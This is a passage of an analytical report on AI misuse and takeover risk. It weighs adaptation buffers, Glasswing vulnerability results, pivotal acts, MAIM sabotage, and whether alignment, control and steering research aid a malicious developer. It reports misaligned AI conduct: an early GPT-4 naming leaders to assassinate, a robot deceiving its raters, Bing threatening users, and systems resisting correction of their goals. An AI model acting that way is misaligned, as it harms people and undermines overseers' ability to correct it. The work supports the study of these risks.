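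A commenter expects AI to produce a hundred years of technological progress in about five, including many lethal technologies, all of which defenders would have to counter in time. The commenter compares this to an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825, which could have been stopped in principle but not by the people of the time. Barak replies that he isn't promising safety. He thinks defenders should be able to hold off hostile systems if their advantage is like that of the United States over North Korea, but not if it is like that of the United States over Russia.

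*Success without dignity* offers a related hope that, if making roughly human-level AI systems do what their operators want takes little effort, such systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. This would help against misalignment, but the director's system would be part of that majority, because it also does what its operator wants.

Barak's argument is strongest for a cult or a small company, which would have far less computing power than its opponents. It is weaker for the head of a powerful state, who might control most of the computing power. North Korea is also a limited example, because nobody has taken away its bombs, and its ruler presumably wants to survive, while a fanatic with the same weapons might not.

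### Using the lead to prepare

Defenders may also have a head start. After a leading developer builds an AI with some dangerous ability, less well-funded actors usually need time to catch up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people should use it to prepare. Critical infrastructure providers could improve their security, for example, and software companies could build the latest AI into their defensive tools. Governments could monitor orders of synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand the systems that detect new diseases. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

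Toner thinks dangerous models can't be kept out of the wrong hands indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon requires less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that controlling real nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

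Toner supports delaying the spread of dangerous models for a while because this lengthens the buffer, but she doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, she wouldn't be optimistic about our chances. Her argument doesn't cover an AI takeover or attempts to control the most advanced systems.

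A careful project that keeps its system completely secret wastes some of the buffer. Hospitals and power companies can't prepare for an ability they don't know exists, and they may first learn of it when the other actor attacks. The project could warn them without giving them the system. It could also use the system to help them, because finding the flaws in one program is a limited task that doesn't require a safe objective for the whole future.

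### What early access achieved in 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders. As one reason for caution, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2. The test left out some of Firefox's normal protections, and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it.

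The programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April with about 50 partners. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because its figure comes from a survey of only some partners.

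Some large organisations benefited. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

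Open-source software did much worse. Anthropic scanned it directly and sent reports to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 and found that 1,726 were real. Help Net Security notes that the 1,900 probably weren't a random sample, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes.

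By November, fixes had fallen further behind findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

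Mythos also tended to rate flaws as more serious than they were. Of the 27 flaws that had received an official catalogue number by May, it rated eight as critical, but reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. An attacker could exploit one of the overrated flaws only if they already had a privileged internal credential. A maintainer who followed the model's ranking would have spent time on less serious flaws.

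These numbers probably make Glasswing look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in the public record. Many findings also hadn't reached a maintainer yet. But the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious even of the early results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complains that Anthropic refused to release details, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The British government's tests partly support him, since GPT-5.5 also did unusually well in them.

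This test of adaptation buffers had mixed results. By October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking, so the buffer was running out around the time of VulnCheck's count. Organisations with large security teams had used the buffer to fix many flaws, but many smaller projects were still waiting for somebody to check the reports. Attackers can also use a published fix against people who haven't installed it, as in GLM-5.3's tests on Firefox, so the buffer has to be long enough for users to install the fixes.

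Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic. This could mean that defenders found them first, or that attackers had little use for them. Defenders may not need to fix every flaw an advanced model can find, only the ones their attackers would find. But an attacker with a system as capable as Mythos would presumably find many of the same flaws, and if defenders left even 1% of 10,000 unfixed, the attacker would have 100 to choose from.

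### Hacking, disease and armies

Defending software with AI is probably easier than defending against diseases or armies, because a defender can search a program for flaws before releasing it and send the same fix to millions of computers.

| | Hacking | Engineered disease | Military attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A capable model and a flaw nobody has fixed | Laboratory skills, materials and a way to release the disease | An army, or factories that can build one |
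| What helps the defender | Finding flaws first and installing fixes | Monitoring, vaccines, protective equipment and clean air | More weapons and early warning |
| What slows the defence | People have to check and install fixes | People have to make and distribute physical goods | Building weapons and factories takes years |
| Whether more computing power helps the defender | Yes, if people can act on what the AI finds | Only partly, because physical supplies take time | Yes, if the defender also has factories and weapons |
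| Likely advantage | Unclear | Probably the attacker's at present | Usually the better-equipped side's, except with nuclear weapons |

The historical record on hacking is fairly encouraging. *The offense defense balance rarely changes* notes that viruses and ransomware still exist but don't threaten a large share of the internet's economy. A commenter replies that this is almost true by definition, because people wouldn't have put so many valuable things on the internet if they couldn't mostly defend them. That caution may not help against a new kind of attacker, since hospitals, banks and power companies are already online.

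Disease is harder to defend against, because a virus copies itself while people have to make and distribute every dose of a vaccine, as PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* points out. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development, but this point doesn't depend on that position. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is more optimistic. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. The lamps and filters would work even against diseases nobody had identified yet. But the comparison assumes that the defenders' AI can use the world's factories as freely as the attacker's can. In practice, someone would have to pay for the equipment and persuade millions of building owners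 to install it, perhaps before most of them believed in the threat.

In a conventional war, the attacker has to defeat armed opponents, so greater resources usually help. A coup at home, where the director could take control of an existing army, would therefore be easier than conquering a well-armed neighbour. Nuclear weapons are the exception because, as Herd observes, setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one.

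The balance between attack and defence therefore depends on what the actor wants. A cult trying to kill as many people as possible would probably choose disease, where defences are weakest. Extortionists could begin with hacking. The director needs people and institutions to keep ruling, so many of the most destructive attacks are useless to him. Good defences in one area protect against actors who depend on that area, but somebody who only wants destruction can choose another.

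### Stopping everyone else with a pivotal act

If defence is likely to fail, the careful project might try to stop other actors before they have a comparable system. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run AI. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power the project would need to prevent others from destroying the world within the next few years, not as a recommendation. He thinks the acts that would work are too far outside acceptable politics to discuss openly.

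A pivotal act requires less than a safe objective for the whole future, because the project would only have to specify one large job and its system would only have to finish that job and stop. But Yudkowsky argues that no weak, harmless system could do such a job. If one could, people could presumably do the job now, without better AI. To destroy every relevant chip, for example, a system would have to operate all over the world, possibly with new technology and against people trying to stop it. A project that trusts its system only with small, supervised jobs would be taking an enormous risk by giving it a job this large.

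Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objects to any plan for one team to use a safe AI to forcibly shut down every other project. Some people he knows think this is the best or only way to reduce the risk, but Critch finds their arguments flawed and thinks the idea harms the institutions that adopt it. If a laboratory announces that it will disable everyone else's computers once it can, other laboratories have a reason to hurry, hide their work or attack first. They can't tell whether it will stop there, and they may regard it as the same kind of dangerous actor it wants to stop.

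In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no system that is safe simply because it is weak could stop everyone else. Critch concludes that people shouldn't encourage a single actor to try, while Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to, because he expects disaster otherwise. Critch's objection is strongest if many people still have time to reduce the danger together, and weaker if the director will launch next week and nobody else can stop him.

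Even then, the project may not act. A commenter on Herd's post points out that a pivotal act would require breaking into other people's computers and possibly injuring people, and that AI companies generally obey the law. The commenter thinks a government is more likely to carry one out, perhaps without calling it that, but might not know how close its rival was and might fear starting a war. The United States didn't destroy the Soviet nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, although doing so might have preserved the US monopoly on nuclear weapons.

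### A coalition with a decisive lead

A group of countries might have more legitimacy than a single laboratory. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop powerful AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its opponents would become more and more isolated, until accepting the same offer was better for them than continuing to compete.

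If this plan worked, the coalition could keep the director from getting a comparable system, or defeat him if he got one. The plan doesn't require everyone to cooperate at the start, but the coalition would have to get a very capable system quickly and keep control of it.

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks a plan to win the AI race would fail. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he argues that trying to win would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would neglect safety. An arms race leaves its winner better off than its loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AI that matches humans at essentially all mental work before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would lose control along with everyone else. He recommends developing controllable AI tools for medicine, transport and other uses, with national safety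 standards that keep more dangerous systems off the market until their developers can show they are safe.

An important source of the disagreement, according to a commenter on Tegmark's article, is that people who mainly fear permanent authoritarian rule are more willing to race than people who mainly fear losing control of AI. The two dangers also depend on different answers to Premise 1. If nobody can steer a very capable system, Tegmark is right that neither side can win. If somebody can, Amodei's coalition could achieve its goal, but a hostile government would have good reason to fear the coalition and act before it succeeded.

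The coalition's own voters might also choose a harmful leader who wanted to keep power, and he would inherit the military superiority that the coalition had built to restrain such leaders. Any version of the plan therefore needs limits on the coalition's leaders that would still work once those leaders no longer depended on human soldiers and officials.

### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

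In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed a way to prevent any country from gaining a dominant lead in AI. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under their plan, if one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly hacking a training run, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage would give each state less reason to seek dominance.

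MAIM has some advantages over the other plans. It doesn't require states to trust one another, and no one has to build a dangerous system to enforce it. Large data centres are also hard to hide and depend on electricity and cooling, which makes them vulnerable. A state could threaten to sabotage a project whether it feared the project would succeed or its owner would lose control of the AI.

But rivals have to know when to act. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, so states may consider military action, including nuclear strikes, before a rival crosses the threshold. The careful project makes this worse, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is holding back a powerful system out of caution or preparing to use it. Letting rivals inspect the project could help, but they might learn enough to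 build their own system.

Sabotage also becomes less useful after training. An attack on a data centre can delay an unfinished system, but a finished one may have copies elsewhere. As training comes to require less computing power, developers can train equally capable systems in smaller facilities, which are harder to find. MAIM could therefore restrain a government that needs an enormous data centre to reach a new level of capability, but not a cult that reaches the same level several years later with much less equipment.

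*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that conventional military strategy can't contain AI at all once it exceeds human ability. That seems too sweeping for an AI that still depends on visible data centres and a human owner with something to lose. Threatening the owner could work as long as he believes his rivals can find the project, would attack it if he continued, and would leave it alone if he stopped.

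## Whether alignment research also helps the other actor

Fear of his own system may restrain the other actor more than any rival's threats, and alignment research could remove that fear. Suppose the careful project discovers how to make a very capable system reliably pursue whatever target its operator sets, and publishes the method in the hope that other laboratories will stop building systems they can't control. The other actor's engineers read the paper too, and a few months later they have built him a system he is no longer afraid to use.

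### Takeover or misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the dilemma behind this scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may take control of the world, because power and resources help with almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, so they could use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with that much power.

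Some philosophers question whether a misaligned AGI would seek so much power. A moderate amount might serve its goal just as well, and conquering the world takes effort it could spend on the goal directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that conquest would take a vastly superior system very little effort. Many goals also have no natural limit. For example, a system whose goal is to maximise pleasure can always use more resources, unlike one whose goal is to have fun tonight.

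An AGI might also have no overall goal, only habits learned in training that different situations trigger. They answer that anything capable enough to count as AGI could almost certainly plan. Training also favours habits that work, which may include gaining power. They consider the takeover argument credible but not proven.

The other half of the dilemma, that alignment implies misuse, doesn't follow from the meaning of "aligned", because it depends on whose goals the system shares. A system that shares only its director's goals gives no weight to anybody else, but one that shares the goals of every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system could be aligned enough not to take over but not obedient enough for a long campaign of conquest. It could also carry out one catastrophic order and then escape control, which would combine both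 dangers.

A statically aligned system shares its operator's current goals, while a dynamically aligned one adapts as those goals change. Suppose the operator wants a minister's support in March and wants him arrested in June. A statically aligned system might still be protecting the minister in June. Static alignment therefore makes long-term plans for misuse harder, but the system can become misaligned as the operator's goals change.

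Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the two risks don't have to trade off, but probably do with present methods. The trade-off is strongest when the actor is someone like the director, who wants to get a particular result and live to enjoy it. Someone who wants everyone dead might accept a misaligned system that kills everyone without direction, so withholding steering methods would do little to stop him.

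### Which methods help the wrong operator

The most widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, a variant that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model provides the feedback instead of people. Developers typically use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

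Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think training for helpfulness and honesty raises misuse risk, because a model that gives accurate, useful answers is also more useful to criminals. Training for harmlessness counteracts this risk, but a developer can leave it out. They note that Constitutional AI's inventors acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless can be separate steps, as they were for GPT-4. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recounts that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and only later to be harmless. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but the other actor could stop after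 training the model to be helpful.

Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Researchers find the pattern of activity that goes with honesty, for example, and strengthen it while the model runs. The same technique can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power, so it also raises misuse risk. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is available to the developer and to anyone who has stolen or downloaded the weights, but not to an ordinary chatbot user.

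Corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown, has a similar drawback. If a laboratory can give the system a new goal after finding a mistake in the old one, whoever seizes the laboratory can too.

Robustness research looks less risky. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, including when a user tries to trick it into helping with a crime. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct route from this work to catastrophic misuse, because it stabilises a system's goals without determining what they are. That is reassuring when the developer is careful and the users may not be. But if the developer is the one with harmful goals, robustness protects those goals, and opponents who try to confuse his system or turn it against him are more likely to fail.

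The paper also recommends research on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent a system from doing serious damage even if it tries to. A developer could, for example, have a weaker but more trusted model check everything the stronger one does. This would also help the director get useful work from a system he didn't trust. Control therefore seems to favor careful developers less than the authors hope, although it could also help them notice misuse by their own staff or users.

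None of these methods is clearly useless to a malicious developer, and some of the most effective are probably very useful. Research on emergent misalignment is another example. A method that stops a narrow fault from spreading to the rest of a model's behavior would also help someone build an AI that sabotages others while staying loyal to its developer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose "worst-case AI safety", a programme that would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over what a system does. One possibility is to restrict systems to goals with clear limits. But customers pay for fine control, so companies have little commercial reason to give it up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in social measures such as outside risk assessments, legal liability and less competitive pressure, which can reduce one danger without increasing the other.

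### How safety work can backfire

Guest and colleagues think alignment research is very valuable overall, but they describe several ways it could increase the danger. The closest to this scenario is the "bad principal" problem. A principal is whoever the system acts for, and better alignment helps a principal who wants to do harm.

Suppose a totalitarian government uses AI to read its citizens' messages. The system misses most dissidents and keeps accusing loyal officials, so the government switches it off. An alignment method that fixes these errors makes the surveillance work. It also makes the system safer for the government, which can then trust it with more.

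If the person who wants to do harm is only a user, alignment research hinders them. A chatbot that does what its developer intends will refuse to help a user build a weapon. Whether alignment reduces misuse depends largely on whether the person controls the system or only uses it.

The "dangerous valley" can catch a developer with no bad intentions. It is the range in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but too dangerous for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release that goes well is worth 10 to the company and 50 to society as a whole, while a catastrophe costs the company 100 and society 10,000. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the company gains by releasing the system when

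10(1 − p) > 100p, or p below about 9%.

Society gains only when

50(1 − p) > 10,000p, or p below about 0.5%.

At a 20% risk, the company keeps the system in the laboratory. If alignment work lowers the risk to 5%, the company releases it, and society's expected result falls from 0 to about −450. The result becomes positive, at about +30, only if further work lowers the risk to, say, 0.2%.

The director also weighs his gains against the risk to himself, so better steering could persuade him to launch. But in his case, even perfect reliability wouldn't make the outcome safe, because the system would carry out his harmful plan as he intended.

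The third problem is that a discovery can speed up work on safeguards but speed up work on dangerous systems more. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away and adequate safeguards are six years away, which leaves one year without protection. A discovery that brings the safeguards forward by one year and the system forward by two leaves two years without protection.

Alignment research can advance AI capabilities by making products better. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, which probably brought OpenAI more money to train its next model. Research into how models work internally can also suggest better designs. One team said its method for handling longer texts "would not have been possible" without inspiration from such research. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental discoveries matter little because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

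Guest and colleagues also worry about a false sense of security. In an early experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people rating it thought it had grasped the object. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and Microsoft could probably have prevented the worst of this with existing methods. Guest and colleagues think it may have been better that Microsoft didn't, because the public learned about misalignment with little harm done, and the same methods might have failed on more capable systems.

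### Which problem to solve first

Premise 1 requires that someone first learn to steer a powerful AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet aim a superintelligence, a breakthrough in steering would make the other actor's plan possible. Until then, anyone who launches a very capable system risks losing control of it.

The table uses invented numbers to show three possible orders of research. The assumptions are that very capable systems exist from the start of year 5 and that the danger ends once both problems are solved. In the first risk column, each year with powerful AI that nobody can steer has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each year with steerable AI but no safe objective has a 4% chance. The last column swaps these rates.

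| Steering solved | Safe objective found | Years without steering | Years with steering but no safe objective | Total risk if losing control is likelier | Total risk if misuse is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | Year 10 | 3 | 2 | 33% | 28% |
| Year 4 | Year 10 | 0 | 5 | 18% | 41% |
| Year 8 | Year 3 | 3 | 0 | 27% | 12% |

Solving steering four years earlier reduces the total risk if losing control is the greater danger, but increases it if misuse is. Finding the objective earlier helps in both cases, though perhaps less than the table suggests, because the director also gets a steerable system in year 8. The careful project would no longer have to wait for an objective, but it would still have to act before the director or be able to stop him.

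Present incentives favour steering. Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems more useful. A safe objective for a system nobody has built yet earns no money, so governments and charities that want that objective to be ready first will probably have to fund it.

The ability to steer an AI may already be well ahead of work on a safe objective. *The best way to align an LLM* suggests that inner alignment may be basically solved for language models. It favours editing the training data, for example by adding more examples of moral behaviour or by adding commentary to bad examples. If this works, the director could presumably add commentary that praises his faction.

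*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes the opposite view, arguing that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which people can readily tell when a model has picked up a bad character. Success with such models is weak evidence of success with a system that is good at hiding its goals. Success with the easy version may still be enough for the director if he relies on less capable systems and supervises them closely.

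The two problems may also be impossible to separate. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* points out that humans didn't get their values by first receiving a well-designed objective and then learning to pursue it. If AI systems can acquire decent values in a similarly untidy way, nobody may need to write down a complete safe objective. But a training process that can instil decent values might well be able to instil the other actor's values too.

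### A goal written in mathematics

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, wants to separate the task of writing a goal from the task of building a real system that pursues it. Her formal-goal programme aims to write the goal entirely in mathematics, such that a machine with unlimited computing power would do good by pursuing it. She insists on mathematics because the meaning of a formula stays the same, while a system's concept of a person, for example, might change as it learns.

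One suggested goal for an AI is to run a particular computer program whose designers expect it to eventually contain a desirable world. This divides the work unusually clearly into choosing the program, which holds everything of value, and building an AI that runs it. Somebody could misuse the second part, because an AI that faithfully runs any program would also run a cruel one.

The director wants to rule real people, so he would need a formula that refers to them, and writing one might delay him for years. He might avoid this delay by taking over the careful project's objective. Another proposal, by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, would have the AI adopt the values of its human predecessor, roughly the person responsible for its existence. If the director launched such an AI, it would adopt his values. Work on a safe objective is therefore safer to share when the objective refers to everyone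 than when it refers to whoever launches the AI.

The programme separates work on the goal from work on the system that pursues it, but Leake counts both as alignment. She wants people working on alignment to succeed before the much larger number working on capabilities, and stresses this order over the order of the two tasks. By that test, a general steering method would count as success for her side even if the goal wasn't ready. In this scenario, it also matters whether a discovery helps more with steering or with the objective.

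### Publishing and secrecy

Leake (2024) argues in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that researchers should share nearly all their ideas about AI only privately with alignment researchers they trust. She reasons that a method that makes AI helpful will help anyone who uses it, and most of the people who could use it are trying to build more powerful systems. She accepts that secrecy would slow alignment research, but thinks publication speeds up the work on more powerful systems more.

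Leake is wary even of telling the public how powerful AI could be. Some people would be frightened, but others would decide to build it, and she thinks one sufficiently strong group of builders could kill everyone.

Readers objected that ideas which greatly improve AI are hard to find, and that other researchers ignore most ideas until somebody shows that they work. On this view, an alignment researcher is unlikely to help the wrong people by accident. Another reader thought people can't do their best thinking in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. These objections are fairly strong for a vague idea in a blog post, but much weaker for a tested method of steering a very capable system, which the other actor could use immediately.

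If the careful project keeps such a method secret, the director may stay too frightened to launch. But a careless company that doesn't share his fear may launch a system it can't control. It would gladly have used the method, if only because controllable products sell better. So secrecy makes more sense if the most likely rival is malicious and knows the risks, and openness makes more sense if it is careless.

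The project could share the method selectively. Guest and colleagues suggest giving some dual-use findings only to people working on safeguards. They concede that this goes against scientific norms and makes errors harder to find, so they think it will often be the wrong choice. The project would also have to decide whom to trust, and that decision could become outdated, because a company that seems merely careless today could have a more ambitious director next year.

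Selective sharing would also be hard for open-weight models because the people who modify them are scattered and often unknown to the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies 16 unsolved technical problems with such models and argues that progress on them requires openness about research methods as well as weights.

A steering method would probably spread between laboratories as other ideas do, so secrecy would only delay it. If a safe objective is one year away, a year's delay could prevent the scenario. If it is ten years away, the same delay still leaves the other actor nine years to direct an AI at harmful goals, and careless developers lack the method during the first year.

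### Systems that refuse

Value alignment avoids the problem when the director needs somebody else's system and can't change it, because the system would refuse his orders. In the central case, however, he trains his own system and can choose not to teach it to refuse.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes this point about superintelligence in general. One well-aligned system may refuse to help a doomsday cult, but that doesn't protect anyone once other organisations build systems with different rules. Armed forces and many open-source groups probably won't accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge from them. They can also use the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones at lower cost.

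Training a system to refuse harmful requests is easy to undo. According to Guest and colleagues, in 2023 anyone with a model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is not much more secure. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) discusses Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The model was bad at designing such viruses, but the developers released it openly, so other people could add the missing knowledge by training it further.

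In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described research on a more flexible approach, which would confine dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a language model that can be switched on or off. This could let a company offer virologists one version and the public another. It wouldn't restrain the director, because he could switch the modules on in his own laboratory.

Nielsen compares AI guardrails to an attempt to make matches safe. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, mostly on making the surroundings harder to burn and fires easier to detect and put out. The comparison is a good argument against relying on refusal alone, but defenders still face the difficulty of preparing hospitals, software and power grids in time.

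A very capable system might protect its own values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, and they want researchers to explore whether a tendency to preserve its goals could help. But such a system might also resist its makers' attempts to correct an error in its values, and someone who stole a copy could try to retrain it as often as they liked without interference.

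Refusal could still hinder the director while he is building his system. AI already does much of the work in developing new AI, and a value-aligned model might refuse to help train a successor loyal only to him, or might warn someone. He would then need human engineers willing to do the work, or a model less likely to refuse. If the best open-weight models remain only months behind the leading closed models, using one might not delay him for long.

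## How the threat changes when the careful project should act

If the careful project fears that someone else will launch first, it could try to persuade the other leading developers to wait too. But as Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI list, if the leaders all waited, they would only postpone the deadline, because weaker actors would still catch up.

Suppose the five most advanced developers all stop on the same day. If the computing power needed to build a given AI system falls tenfold every year, then about three years later a group with a thousandth of the leaders' computing power can build what they declined to build. Somebody then has to persuade that group to stop, and later a larger number of even smaller groups.

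Yudkowsky also thinks the time limit is only part of the difficulty, because developers have to get the first really dangerous system right on the first attempt. He thinks that, by historical standards, either problem alone would threaten humanity.

If he is right, the careful project can't wait forever. But the project in the story needs a delay of only three years, so a delay can still be very valuable. How long the project should wait depends on how quickly waiting makes its system safer, how likely the other actor is to launch in the meantime, and how bad that launch would be.

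### When waiting stops paying

A small model illustrates how these three things interact. The model is original to this report, and all its numbers are invented.

The project's own success is worth 1 and its own failure, say extinction, is worth 0. If the other actor launches first, the result is worth v, which is negative if that result is worse than extinction. The other actor launches at a constant rate h per year. After T years of research, the project's system has a chance of success of

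s(T) = 1 − exp(−rT),

where r is the speed of the research. With r = 0.5, each year removes about 39% of the remaining chance of failure. With h = 0.2, the other actor has about an 18% chance of launching in any given year.

If the project plans to launch after T years, it gets there first with probability exp(−hT). The expected value of the plan is therefore

V(T) = exp(−hT) s(T) + (1 − exp(−hT)) v.

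Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

s′(T) = h(s(T) − v).

The left side is the safety the project gains by waiting a moment longer. The right side is the chance that the other actor launches in that moment, multiplied by how much worse that would be than launching now. The project should wait as long as the left side is larger. For this particular s(T), the best time is

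T = (1/r) ln[(r + h) / (h(1 − v))],

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less.

The table uses r = 0.5 throughout.

| Rival's launch rate h | Value of rival going first v | Best time to launch | Chance of success at launch | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.9 years | 86% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.5 years | 71% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1.1 years | 43% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −2.5 | Immediately | 0% | 0 |
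| 0.05 | −1 | 3.4 years | 82% | 0.53 |

When the other actor's launch would be exactly as bad as the project's own failure (v = 0), the project accepts a 29% chance of disaster. When the other actor's launch would be worse, at v = −1, the project accepts a 57% chance. At v = −2.5, it immediately launches a system it knows will fail, because it prefers certain extinction to the risk that the other actor launches first.

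In the last row, cutting the rival's rate from 0.2 to 0.05 triples how long the project can wait before acting and nearly doubles its chance of success. In this model, the chance of success and the expected value depend only on v and the ratio of r to h, so halving the rival's rate raises both exactly as much as doubling the speed of the project's research. A project with money to spend should therefore compare the benefits of hiring another team of researchers, improving protection against theft, and pursuing diplomacy.

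A secure lead helps for the same reason. If no rival can launch for two years and h is 0.2 after that, the project should use the whole two years, even at v = −1, and launch with a 63% chance of success.

The model assumes that the project's success ends the danger. If its system works but doesn't stop the other actor, hurrying may gain nothing. The model also assumes that the project knows its own s(T), which nobody has a reliable way to measure. If the research is going half as fast as the project believes, launching after 1.1 years gives a 24% chance of success rather than 43%.

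### When hurrying brings the rival forward

The model's main flaw is that h stays the same whatever the project does. In reality, rivals would probably notice the project hurrying and hurry too.

The project and its rivals can each respond reasonably to the other and still leave the project with no chance of success. Suppose the project starts with h = 0.2 and v = −1, and brings its launch forward to 1.1 years from now. Its rivals hear about this, and h rises to 0.3. The project's best launch time is then about seven months away, with a 25% chance of success. If the rivals respond again and h reaches 0.4, the best time is under three months away and the chance of success is 11%. At h = 0.5, the project should launch immediately, with no chance of success.

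There is some experimental evidence that people in a race behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved participants along faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices. However, the setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show what people would do if a disaster would hit everyone.

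The reaction can also work in the project's favour, because a follower who copies the leader slows down when the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. The 12 months is an assumption from an earlier scenario, and the 81% follows from it, so neither number measures a real rival. It is more informative to compare this follower with one that has as much computing power as the leader, and so depends less on copying. The second follower catches up in 4.4 months.

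Gan also finds that a country can make the world less safe by slowing only its own developers. In his example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raises the global chance. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

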